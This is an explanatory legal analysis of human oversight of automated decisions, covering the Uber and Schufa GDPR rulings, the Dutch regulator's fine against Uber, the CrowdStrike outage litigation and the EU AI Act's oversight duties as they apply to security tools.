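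In July 2026 the FTC (2026) asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about AI accuracy and state laws. The agency criticized Colorado's AI law for appearing to push companies to alter their models' outputs. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026), the FTC would use Section 5 against AI companies that distort outputs toward undisclosed objectives, including ideological ones.

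Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology* notes that the FTC had presented the case as its first enforcement action on alleged discrimination by automated decisions. That part of the case now has less obvious support at the agency, but the unfairness count does not depend on it. The count is based on harm from false matches and the lack of reasonable steps to prevent that harm, so the FTC could bring a similar claim over a system that was equally inaccurate for everyone.

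## Uber's fraud deactivations: when a court finds human review symbolic

Uber, like Rite Aid, said that employees reviewed its software's accusations. Between 2018 and 2020, the company closed several drivers' accounts after fraud detection software flagged them. The drivers sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, and Uber answered that staff had examined every case. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber had not shown that this review was real for three of the four drivers. The central issue was Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which restricts the use of software alone to make important decisions about people.

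### From fraud signal to closed account

Uber's software applied dozens of rules to drivers' behavior. For example, a driver who repeatedly canceled rides within a short time might trigger a signal for "cancellation fraud". Uber said two members of its operational risk team then made the final decision, according to *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the Serbian law firm BDK Advokati. Uber also said its internal protocols required them to analyze facts beyond the software's output before confirming or ruling out fraud. The two had to agree, according to the case summary in WageIndicator's *March 2021*.

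As described, this is a demanding form of prior approval, since many security teams would let a single analyst confirm a lockout. But the drivers saw none of this review. Each received a message saying that Uber had closed the account for fraud and that the decision was final. Three of the four messages gave no details of the alleged fraud.

Uber won in the lower court in 2021. Dutch civil courts treat a statement as proven if the other side does not contest it, and the drivers had not contested Uber's description of the risk team's work, according to the legal blog EU Law Analysis (2021). The court therefore accepted that people had made the decisions, and it did not examine what those people did. On appeal, the drivers argued that there had been no meaningful human intervention.

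### Article 22 step by step

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. Regulators read this right as a general prohibition, which applies whether or not the person objects. The prohibition covers a case only if all three of its conditions are met.

There must be a decision about a person, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal effect on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Automated processing includes profiling, which is the use of personal data to evaluate or predict someone's behavior. Ending a driver's contract is a legal effect, and the loss of income is significant in its own right, so the Uber case depended on whether the decisions rested solely on automated processing.

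Guidance from the EU's data protection authorities keeps that word from becoming a loophole. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch note on the ruling, summarizes the guidance as requiring human involvement to be more than symbolic and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

A solely automated decision is still lawful if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person has given explicit consent. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorizes automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

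Legislators outside the EU have widely copied the right to human intervention, a form of after-the-fact review. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) discusses 19 policies that restrict solely automated decisions and finds such a right in 12.

Two of the GDPR's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that courts use to interpret its articles, mention security. Recital 49 recognizes network and information security, such as preventing unauthorized access and stopping malicious code, as a legitimate interest if the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. That helps a company justify collecting and analyzing login records, but it does not address whether software may lock someone out on its own. Recital 71, which is more relevant to that question, says that EU or national law may authorize automated decisions for purposes that include monitoring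 fraud and ensuring the security and reliability of a service. A company still needs a law that does so, because a recital cannot create an exception by itself.

### The evidence of review that Uber lacked

The Court of Appeal began with Uber's privacy statement, in which the company told users that it made an "automated decision" when it deactivated people it had identified as fraudsters. The court also noted how general the deactivation messages were (Biber, 2024, *Between Humans and Machines*). The messages did not name the conduct, which a reviewer who had confirmed fraud from the facts of a case should be able to do.

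Uber replied that staff in Kraków, Poland, had investigated each signal by hand. The court found nothing to show that their work was "much more than a purely symbolic act". TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* reports that Uber had not explained the reviewers' qualifications or knowledge, or how they had influenced the outcome. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court also found no examples or figures of cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent.

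The fourth driver lost on different evidence. Uber stated that it had interviewed this driver before closing the account, and nobody disputed that. The court considered this enough to make real human intervention plausible.

Whether a reviewer interviewed the driver is an imperfect test of human review. An interview shows that the reviewer had information from outside the software and that the driver had a chance to offer an innocent explanation. But a reviewer can hold an interview and then follow the software anyway. Another reviewer might check the decision more carefully by studying trip records for an hour without calling anyone, but would have less evidence to show a court.

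Uber lost because it could not prove that its Kraków team did more than blindly approve the software's signals. The court did not find that this was all the team did. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) observes that outsiders can hardly ever prove whether a person really made a decision, and a driver who has only a form message is in that position. The ruling puts the burden of proof on the company, which holds the records and employs the reviewers. Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, treats the rejection of Uber's "humans in the loop" as the significant part of the judgment.

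Uber said it was disappointed that the court had not recognized its "robust processes", including meaningful human review. It added that the rulings concerned only a few drivers in very specific circumstances. The second point is fair, since another company with better evidence could win under the same test.

### What Uber had to disclose

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions covered by Article 22. The court ordered Uber to tell the three drivers which factors it had considered and how much weight each had at an aggregate level. The information had to be complete enough for them to understand the reasons for the decision.

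Uber objected that this would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters get around its controls. The court accepted that a company may have information to protect, but it found Uber's complete refusal disproportionate and unnecessary because Uber could have given a partial explanation. In a linked judgment, the court ordered the ride-hailing company Ola to disclose information about the "fraud probability scores" it calculated for drivers.

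The court limited this right to solely automated decisions, so the driver whom Uber interviewed also lost the claim for information. As a result, a person whose case gets a genuine review may learn less about the software than a person whose case gets none. Metikoš criticizes this reading because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes. Austria's data protection authority had taken a broader view in 2020, granting a request for information about a decision that was not fully automated.

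Uber did not quickly give the drivers the explanation the court had ordered. Instead, it sent them more details about its human review, which the court had already dismissed as symbolic, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, an account by the drivers' union. On October 5, 2023, the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Uber had failed to comply in the case of two drivers. By then, the penalty of €4,000 a day had reached €584,000, for 146 days, and was still growing. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), a record by an EU agency, gives the same amounts.

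### When the score is already the decision

The Uber ruling concerned reviewers at the end of the process. Later that year, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a case in which one company ran the software and another made the final decision. Schufa, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to pay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. A woman who was refused a loan after a poor score asked Schufa how it had calculated the score. The agency explained only the basics and treated the rest as a trade secret. It also argued that the bank made the decision, not Schufa.

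The Court of Justice disagreed in December 2023 (C-634/21). It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the business that receives it "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The Advocate General had reasoned that a score can predetermine the bank's answer and make the final step a formality. Biber explains that a narrower reading would also leave a gap in protection, because applicants could not use the rights attached to automated decisions against the company that scored them.

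The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a person at the end of the process. If a bank employee signs every refusal but nearly always follows Schufa's score, Schufa has already made the automated decision by producing the score. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* draws the related conclusion that a company could provide the human oversight the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems and still be making an automated decision under the GDPR.

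The Court did not say how strongly a business must draw on a score. If an analyst confirms 98% of a security tool's verdicts, the agreement rate alone doesn't show whether the analyst is deferring to the tool or the tool is right 98% of the time. The cases where the analyst disagreed, and records of what the analyst looked at in the others, would be better evidence.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, concerned the explanation owed to a person subject to an automated decision. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check suggested she could not afford it. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step of the calculation would be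 enough. The Court suggested that a company might explain how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

A company that relies on trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law may not exclude trade secrets from disclosure as a general rule. This procedure is more precise than the Amsterdam ruling, which rejected a total refusal but left Uber to work out what a partial answer should contain. In November 2025 a German administrative court ordered Schufa to explain individual scores, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*.

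### The fine for temporary suspensions

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Unlike the drivers in the Amsterdam case, many of them objected to temporary blocks, which Uber's systems imposed on suspicion of fraud, such as a needless detour to raise the fare. The regulator also objected to blocks for low customer ratings, some of them permanent. The Dutch authority found no human intervention at all, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French regulator that cooperated on the case.

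Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber said suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never closed an account permanently without human review. Uber also said that only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. The regulator responded to the claim about brief suspensions by saying that drivers lost their income from Uber for as long as they were blocked.

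If the courts uphold that view, a company cannot use a careful review of the permanent decision to justify an automatic temporary one. The two need separate analysis because the temporary block can do significant harm before a reviewer opens the case. Uber has appealed, and no court had given a final decision by October 2026, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

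The penalty was about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 worldwide turnover, against a legal maximum of 4%. It does not compensate the drivers, so a Swiss digital rights group that helped them is preparing a class action to seek compensation.

### An employee locked out by a security tool

Suppose a security tool at a European company detects the finance employee from the earlier example logging in at night from an unfamiliar device and immediately locks the account. This time the login is legitimate because the employee is working late on a new laptop.

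The login records are personal data, and the lockout is a decision about an identifiable person. The lockout is also solely automated, because nobody saw the case before the tool acted. An analyst who releases the account the next morning corrects the decision, but the original decision was still solely automated.

Whether the effect is significant depends on what the lockout does to the employee. If a phone call restores access in ten minutes, Article 22 probably does not apply. A courier or freelancer who earns nothing while locked out is in much the same position as an Uber driver. A salaried employee who loses two days of access but no pay falls somewhere in between, and none of these rulings dealt with such a case. The consequences could be more serious if the employer treats the alert as evidence of misconduct and suspends the employee, but that would normally be a separate decision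 that needs its own review.

If the effect is significant, the employer needs an exception. Consent is a weak basis because regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer. A general legal duty to keep systems secure does not clearly authorize automated decisions about individuals. The employer's best argument is that the lockout was necessary for the employment contract, which depends on working systems. Regulators interpret "necessary" strictly and ask whether a less intrusive method would have worked. If an intruder appears to be in a finance mailbox at 3 a.m., waiting for an analyst could defeat the purpose of the lockout. The argument is weaker if the account is still locked by mid-morning, when staff are available.

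The company could instead require an analyst to approve each lockout. After the Amsterdam ruling, a click on an approval button would be weak evidence of real review. The company would want to show that the analyst knew how to investigate a suspicious login, looked at more than the tool's score and sometimes rejected its recommendation. The ISC2 guidance, discussed later, covers the records needed to show this. Calling the employee would help in court, as the interview helped Uber, and it is often the quickest way to find out who logged in. The analyst has to call a known number rather than send an email, because an intruder who controls the mailbox could reply.

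Schufa's case also raises the question of whether a security tool's vendor is responsible for the decision to block a login. Many security products calculate a risk score in the vendor's cloud and send it to the customer, whose system blocks any login above a threshold, much as a bank draws strongly on a credit score. But Schufa calculated scores for its own business, while a security vendor often handles data on the customer's behalf and under its instructions. When it does, the GDPR generally leaves responsibility for the decision with the customer. The Court's wording also refers to contracts, so it is uncertain whether the ruling applies to account access.

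The approach to explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* suits a lockout fairly well. The company could tell the employee that the unfamiliar device and the hour triggered the lock, and that the same login from the old laptop would not have. If the company worried that even this explanation would help intruders, it could ask the regulator or court to weigh the risk, but it is unclear how much weight they would give to secrecy for security rather than commercial reasons.

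Article 22 does little to help customers harmed by a wrongly closed alert, because the tool has not made a decision about them in the usual sense. They would have to rely on the company's separate duty under the GDPR to protect personal data.

### Human involvement in UK and California law

In draft guidance from March 2025, the Dutch data protection authority tried to make the European test more concrete by saying that reviewers must have real authority to overrule the algorithm and must use it when the case warrants. UK and Californian lawmakers have instead put definitions into their rules.

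| Rules | What counts as human involvement | What follows without it, for a significant decision |
|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, with guidance and rulings | More than a symbolic act, by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision | A ban, unless an exception applies |
| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | "Meaningful" involvement, considering how far profiling produced the decision | Usually permission, with safeguards |
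| California: privacy regulations | A reviewer who can interpret the output, analyzes it with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision | Notice, access to information, and an opt-out or human appeal in many cases |

The UK Act reverses the European rule by generally allowing companies to make significant decisions by automated means, with tighter limits for sensitive data. The company must inform people and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards apply only when a decision lacks meaningful human involvement. The Act gives little detail on what makes involvement meaningful, but ministers can specify cases that do or do not qualify.

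*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that this vagueness could let a company avoid the safeguards by adding a reviewer who contributes almost nothing. It recommends active, recorded human review for legally significant uses. The Amsterdam ruling does not bind British courts, but it is an example of what they might ask for. Some of the drivers in that case worked in Britain. James Farrar, who led the organization that supported them, said in 2023 that the UK government was planning to strip workers of the protections they had just won.

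California's regulations are more specific, requiring that the reviewer know how to interpret the software's output, analyze it with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. These criteria closely match the questions Uber could not answer in Amsterdam. They also match Uber's written protocol, so a company with good written procedures could still fail if its reviewers do not follow them.

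Businesses that already use such systems for significant decisions must comply by January 1, 2027. The rules cover decisions on hiring, pay, suspension and termination, among others. They probably don't cover a brief security lockout, but it would be much easier to argue that they cover an automated termination for suspected fraud. Businesses may also omit from their explanations any information that would compromise their ability to detect security incidents or resist fraud. This gives security teams clearer guidance on what they can keep secret than they have in Europe, where this is decided case by case.

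### The proposal to change Article 22

The European Commission proposed a new version of Article 22 in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The article would list the conditions under which a company may make automated decisions, instead of stating a right not to be subject to them. The three exceptions would remain, but a company relying on the contract exception could automate a decision even if a person could have made the same one.

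In the locked-out employee's case, the rewording of Article 22 would remove much of the argument over whether an analyst was available. The employer would still have to show that the decision itself was necessary for the contract, and the employee could still ask for human intervention and contest the lockout. PPC Land suggests that regulators would have analyzed Uber's suspensions differently under the new text. That seems right for the ban on automated decisions, but the Dutch authority also fined Uber for not informing drivers properly, and the new text would not excuse that.

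The proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council. It was not yet law when the Dutch authority announced the fine in August 2026, and the authority applied the existing prohibition.

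## The CrowdStrike outage: who answers for an automated security update

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that had passed an automated check, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. The outage didn't involve an AI decision, but it matters for AI security decisions because a trusted security tool relied on that check to act on millions of machines at once. The lawsuits that followed concern who pays for such a failure.

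### Twenty-one fields, twenty values

CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs a program called a sensor on each protected computer. New versions of the sensor include new code and AI models. Between versions, CrowdStrike sends out rapid-response content, small configuration files in which its engineers describe patterns of suspicious behavior. The sensor compares activity on the computer with these patterns, so the company can respond to a new attack technique without changing the program. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) classifies this content as "behavioral heuristics", separate from the sensor's AI.

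In February 2024, a new sensor version added a template for detecting attacks that misuse named pipes, a Windows feature through which programs exchange data. The template's definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied values for only 20. The mismatch did no harm for five months because every pattern CrowdStrike released for the template had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts any value, so the sensor never had to look up the missing one.

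At 04:09 UTC on July 19, CrowdStrike released an update meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The update contained two new patterns, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field. When Windows next sent a relevant notification, the sensor tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20. It read the memory just past the end of the list, which did not hold a valid address.

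An error like this in an ordinary application usually closes only that application. Part of the Falcon sensor runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, so the whole computer crashed. Because that part loads early in startup, many machines crashed again on every restart until someone repaired them by hand. Ten days later, about 99% of the sensors were back online.

### Why the automated check passed the file

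Before release, a program called the Content Validator compared the new patterns with the template's definition. The definition listed 21 fields, so a pattern that used all 21 matched it. The validator did not run the patterns in the sensor, where the missing value would have caused a crash.

Earlier tests had missed the mismatch because they used wildcards too. CrowdStrike had run 12 automated test cases and a stress test on the template, and the first few releases worked on customers' machines. The company also certifies each sensor version through a Microsoft testing program, but only with the pattern files that exist at the time, so certification cannot cover a file that engineers write months later.

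A human reviewer might well have approved the file. CrowdStrike's engineers write patterns in an interface that takes its fields from the same definitions the validator used, so a colleague reading the new pattern would have seen nothing out of place. The useful check was to run the file on a computer. At Rite Aid, by contrast, employees could have caught some errors by looking carefully at two photos.

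CrowdStrike then sent the file out without a staged release, in which a vendor updates a small group of machines first and waits before updating more. Shareholders who later sued the company said one of its executives, Adam Meyers, had told Congress that it had neither tested such updates in a pre-production environment nor released them in phases. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas summarized their complaint in *In re CrowdStrike Holdings, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2026). Rapid-response content was designed to go out quickly, so the error quickly reached an estimated 8.5 million devices at airlines, banks, healthcare companies and other businesses, as Information Age reports.

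### What CrowdStrike changed

By August 2024, CrowdStrike had made or announced several changes. Most are technical limits, which work without anyone judging a particular update.

| Change | Effect | Human judgment or technical limit |
|---|---|---|
| Field count when engineers build the sensor | Reveals a mismatch between definition and code | Technical limit |
| Bounds check in the sensor | Stops it from reading past the end of the list | Technical limit |
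| Stricter validator | Rejects patterns that need more values than the sensor supplies | Technical limit |
| Tests of every new pattern | Reveal faults before release | Mostly technical, though people design the tests |
| Staged deployment | Sends updates to a small group, then to wider ones | Technical limit on reach; CrowdStrike does not specify whether a person approves each step |
| Customer control | Lets customers choose where and when updates install | Human judgment, exercised through settings |
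| Outside review | Two security firms examine the code, and a separate review covers the quality process | Human judgment, but not on each update |

None of these changes requires a person at CrowdStrike to approve every update. That seems reasonable, since a reviewer reading the July file would probably have missed the fault.

Staged deployment limits the damage even when every earlier check fails. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of the affected machines and stopped there, it would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. (Companies can also limit the reach of an action inside their own networks, a measure covered with the ISC2 guidance.)

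Staged rollout works best when failures are easy to see. CrowdStrike lists crashes, sudden increases in false positives and performance problems as faults that staging can contain. An update that made the sensor miss attacks might cause none of these and pass through every stage. Staging also delays protection for the machines updated last, which matters if attackers are already using the technique the update is meant to detect. Customers who choose their own update times now make part of that trade-off themselves.

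A similar failure occurred in 2010, when an update to McAfee's antivirus software wrongly identified a Windows system file as malware and disabled computers around the world. The shareholders alleged that McAfee had not released that update in phases either, and that George Kurtz, now CrowdStrike's chief executive, was a chief technology officer there at the time. The McAfee case is closer to an AI error than CrowdStrike's is, because the software misclassified a file and acted on that mistake everywhere. Staged release would limit the damage from an AI model's false positives just as it would from a faulty antivirus update.

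### Delta's losses and the limits in the contract

Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights. It put its lost revenue and added expenses at $550 million and its fuel savings at $50 million, according to KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*. A lawyer for CrowdStrike replied that the company's liability should be under $10 million, according to the Associated Press' *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024). If that is right, Delta could recover at most about 2% of its $500 million net loss.

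The difference comes largely from the contract. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* describes a June 2022 agreement that limits CrowdStrike's liability and excludes consequential damages, which are knock-on losses such as revenue lost to canceled flights. Such limits are common because vendors tie the amount they will risk to the size of the contract. In TechTarget's example, a $100,000 agreement would make little sense for a vendor if it carried $20 million in potential liability. But a customer's losses depend on how much it relies on its computers, so a modest software fee is a poor measure of them.

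Insurance can cover part of the gap. According to Insurance Business's *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026), United Airlines says seven of its cyber insurers paid its claim for the outage and is suing an eighth, Homesite, over a $5 million share.

### The claims that survived

On October 25, 2024, Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court. Its complaint (Delta Air Lines, 2024) made seven claims, including breach of contract, gross negligence, computer trespass and fraud, and sought legal fees and punitive damages. CrowdStrike brought its own case in federal court. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that the company asked for a ruling that it had not been grossly negligent and that its liability was limited.

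Gross negligence is roughly a failure to take even slight care. Courts often refuse to let a contract excuse it, so Delta might avoid the cap by proving it. CrowdStrike asked the Georgia court to dismiss the case, arguing that Delta was trying to escape the agreement. According to NBC Philadelphia, CrowdStrike relied on Georgia's economic loss rule, under which a party whose only harm from a broken contract is financial must generally sue under the contract rather than for negligence.

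Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let much of Delta's case against CrowdStrike go ahead on May 16, 2025. She cited Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update "on one computer", and a remark by CrowdStrike's president that the company had done something "horribly wrong". Stempel reports for Reuters that the surviving claims also include computer trespass and a narrower fraud claim over an alleged promise not to introduce an unauthorized "back door" into Delta's computers.

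Press accounts of the ruling differ. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* reports that the judge threw out the claims of fraud, product liability and deceptive business practices. ch-aviation reports that Delta withdrew two claims and that the judge dismissed only parts of the fraud claim. The second account fits better with Stempel's and would also leave the contract claim in place.

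A plaintiff can survive a motion to dismiss fairly easily because the judge has to assume that its factual allegations are true. AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* (2025) quotes Ellerbe on the "indulgent standards" that apply. CrowdStrike's lawyer still expected the judge to reject the case or limit damages to "single-digit millions of dollars".

### Shareholders and passengers

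CrowdStrike's shareholders sued because its stock had fallen by nearly 32% in the days after the outage. They argued that the company had misled them about its testing. Kurtz had told investors, "We test more than anyone else", and the company had promised on its website that it always tried new services on a small group first.

Judge Robert Pitman dismissed the shareholders' case on January 12, 2026. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that they did not plausibly allege that many of the statements were materially false or that CrowdStrike intended to defraud anyone. According to Particle.news' *U.S. Judge Dismisses CrowdStrike Investor Fraud Suit Over 2024 Outage*, the judge found two remarks questionable but not enough to establish intent. A&O Shearman's summary, *WDOT dismisses putative securities class action against cybersecurity company*, adds that a general motive to raise profits and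 the share price did not establish intent either.

The shareholders could have amended their complaint but chose not to. According to CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, the court entered final judgment on January 28 and the shareholders did not appeal. Other shareholders then dropped a related suit against executives and board members, according to Bloomberg Law's *CrowdStrike Shareholders Drop Board Suit Over Massive IT Outage* (2026).

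Airline passengers also sued CrowdStrike and lost. In a press release, CrowdStrike (2025) explains that a federal law deregulating the airlines overrides state-law claims related to airline services. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2026) upheld the dismissal on May 20, 2026, without giving reasons. Passengers had more success against Delta. A federal judge ruled in May 2025 that the airline must face a proposed class action over refunds, even though CrowdStrike, its supplier, had caused the original failure.

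The courts dismissed the investors' and passengers' suits without finding that CrowdStrike had tested its update adequately. The investors needed to show deception, and the passengers' claims failed because they concerned the airline industry, so a company could win both cases even if it had tested its update badly.

### What the customer agreed to

Delta's suit could decide more than the others, but CrowdStrike's quarterly report for the period ending April 30, 2026 describes it as still in discovery, the stage at which the parties exchange evidence. News outlets had reported no verdict or settlement by early December. No court has decided whether sending an untested update to every customer at once is gross negligence, or how much of its loss Delta must bear under the contract.

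Even without a judgment against it, CrowdStrike had recorded about $196 million in outage-related expenses by April 2026, after subtracting expected insurance payments. The company describes its settlement offers to customers as immaterial in amount and fully insured, so little of that sum appears to come from those offers.

Delta's trespass claim bears most directly on what a customer permits when it installs software that acts by itself. Delta bought Falcon and let it run on its computers, but alleges that CrowdStrike installed the faulty update without Delta's knowledge or consent. It also accuses CrowdStrike of secretly changing how it delivered updates to avoid regulatory scrutiny. If Delta proves this and wins, permission to protect a computer would not automatically cover every change the vendor makes to it. A loss would give customers more reason to limit automatic changes in their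 contracts and settings.

CrowdStrike's new update controls could weaken this argument in future cases. A customer who could have delayed an update but chose immediate delivery will find it harder to deny having consented. But that choice shouldn't excuse a vendor that skipped a basic test, because the customer can't inspect the vendor's testing before each update arrives.

Responsibility for how long Delta took to recover is a separate dispute. According to ASIS International, CrowdStrike says that it owes only what the contract provides and that Delta recovered slowly. Disruption did ease faster at other airlines. A court could find CrowdStrike responsible for the crash but not for all five days of cancellations. A customer's fallback procedures, such as those GAO proposes for government, would then be relevant to how much it can collect in damages.

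The case would be less useful for judging a mistaken AI verdict. CrowdStrike's mismatch was a plain defect that a single test could have exposed. Even a detector with the 99% precision Microsoft states will sometimes isolate a healthy machine, and a customer who turns it on accepts some of that risk. To show gross negligence, the customer would need evidence beyond a single wrong verdict, such as proof that the vendor released a new model to everyone without testing it.

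## The EU AI Act: human oversight duties and the position of cybersecurity tools

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places duties on companies that sell or use certain AI systems before anything goes wrong, whereas Delta's lawsuit is about who must pay after a security product has failed. For systems the Act classes as high-risk, the duties include automatic logging and oversight by competent people. Most AI tools in a SOC probably fall outside this class, partly because of one sentence about cybersecurity in the Act's recitals. Tools that judge employees or recognize faces are more likely to be classed as high-risk. Amendments in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 at the earliest.

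### How the Act sorts AI systems

The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a guide to the law's timetable, shows four levels of risk. The Act bans some practices, such as inferring workers' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. High-risk systems are legal but carry heavy duties. Some other systems, such as chatbots, carry disclosure duties, and the rest carry almost no duties.

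A system can be high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent safety assessment. It can also be high-risk if its purpose appears in Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas, including biometrics, critical infrastructure and employment. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, classifies it.

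Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), adding a human reviewer does not take a system off the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, because the reviewer does not change what the system is for. By contrast, genuine human review can take a decision outside the ban on certain fully automated decisions in Article 22 of the GDPR. A vendor that adds an approval step may therefore help its customers under the GDPR without changing its own position under the AI Act. The draft also treats linked components, including AI agents that work together, as one system if their joint output influences a listed decision, so dividing the work among several agents that each look harmless does not avoid the duties for high-risk systems.

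Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that do only minor work, such as sorting documents into fixed folders. Under the draft, ranking or scoring material for a reviewer goes beyond a narrow procedural task. A system that profiles people can never use the exemption.

The guidelines are not binding. The opening part of the same draft, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), leaves authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice. The Commission accepted comments until July 23, 2026, according to its web page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

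### Logs, oversight and the deployer's duties

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risky situations and monitor how the system operates. The Act specifies minimum contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, which must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. For other systems, a provider could argue that a much less detailed log is enough.

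Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
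- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The product must let users override it, and an inspector can test whether it does. Users' awareness of automation bias is harder to inspect. A provider might try to meet the awareness requirement with an on-screen warning and a training module, and the experiments discussed later suggest how much such measures can achieve. Designing a safe stop also takes more thought in security than in a factory, because if an analyst halts a containment tool during an attack, the machines it has isolated may stay offline while the others lose protection.

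Article 14 does not generally require prior human approval, so a tool could act first and let an analyst reverse the action if that is adequate for the risk. The exception is remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately verify and confirm a match before the organization acts on it. EU or national law may waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, border and asylum authorities.

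The value of the two-person check depends on how independent the reviewers are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. Both will confirm only 4% of them (0.2 × 0.2) if their errors are unrelated, but 20% if the second reviewer copies the first. For two reviewers looking at the same blurred photo, the rate will be somewhere in between. Requiring two confirmations also means rejecting more correct matches. If each reviewer independently rejects 5% of these, the check will reject nearly 10%.

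Article 26 sets the duties of the deployer, the organization that uses the system. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, and if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months, which may be too short if an employee disputes a dismissal or an intrusion is discovered late.

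Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Deployers must also inform people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

### What Recital 55 excludes

Annex III includes AI systems that serve as safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Recital 55 describes such components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity or the health and safety of people and property. It adds that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety components.

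*Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a summary of the draft guidelines by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, lists a further condition that the operator must be a "critical entity" that a member state has designated under a separate EU directive. The same tool at a water company without that status would fall outside the infrastructure entry.

Most SOC tools would not be high-risk even without Recital 55. An AI model that closes malware alerts at a retailer, for example, has no purpose on the Annex III list, and the law enforcement entry does not cover it. The draft gives the example of an accounting firm that uses AI to detect money laundering because the law requires it to. The firm acts on its own behalf, not for the police, and the same reasoning should apply to a company looking for intruders on its own network.

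Article 4 already applies to these tools. It requires companies to support the AI literacy of staff and others who operate AI systems on their behalf, which would include an outsourced SOC. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, softened this duty. Companies must now "take measures" but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level of literacy.

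### A tool that isolates servers

If a designated water supplier uses an AI agent to isolate servers that appear to be infected, Recital 55 suggests that the agent is not high-risk, because its purpose is cybersecurity. Similarly, according to McCann FitzGerald, the draft guidelines include AI for cybersecurity monitoring of energy grid networks among their examples of systems that are not high-risk.

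However, the draft classes an AI system as high-risk if it looks for anomalies in an electricity grid's data to monitor load distribution, grid stability or shutdown procedures. A cybersecurity tool might apply similar methods to some of the same data. If a vendor sold one product for both jobs, that product would not be solely for cybersecurity.

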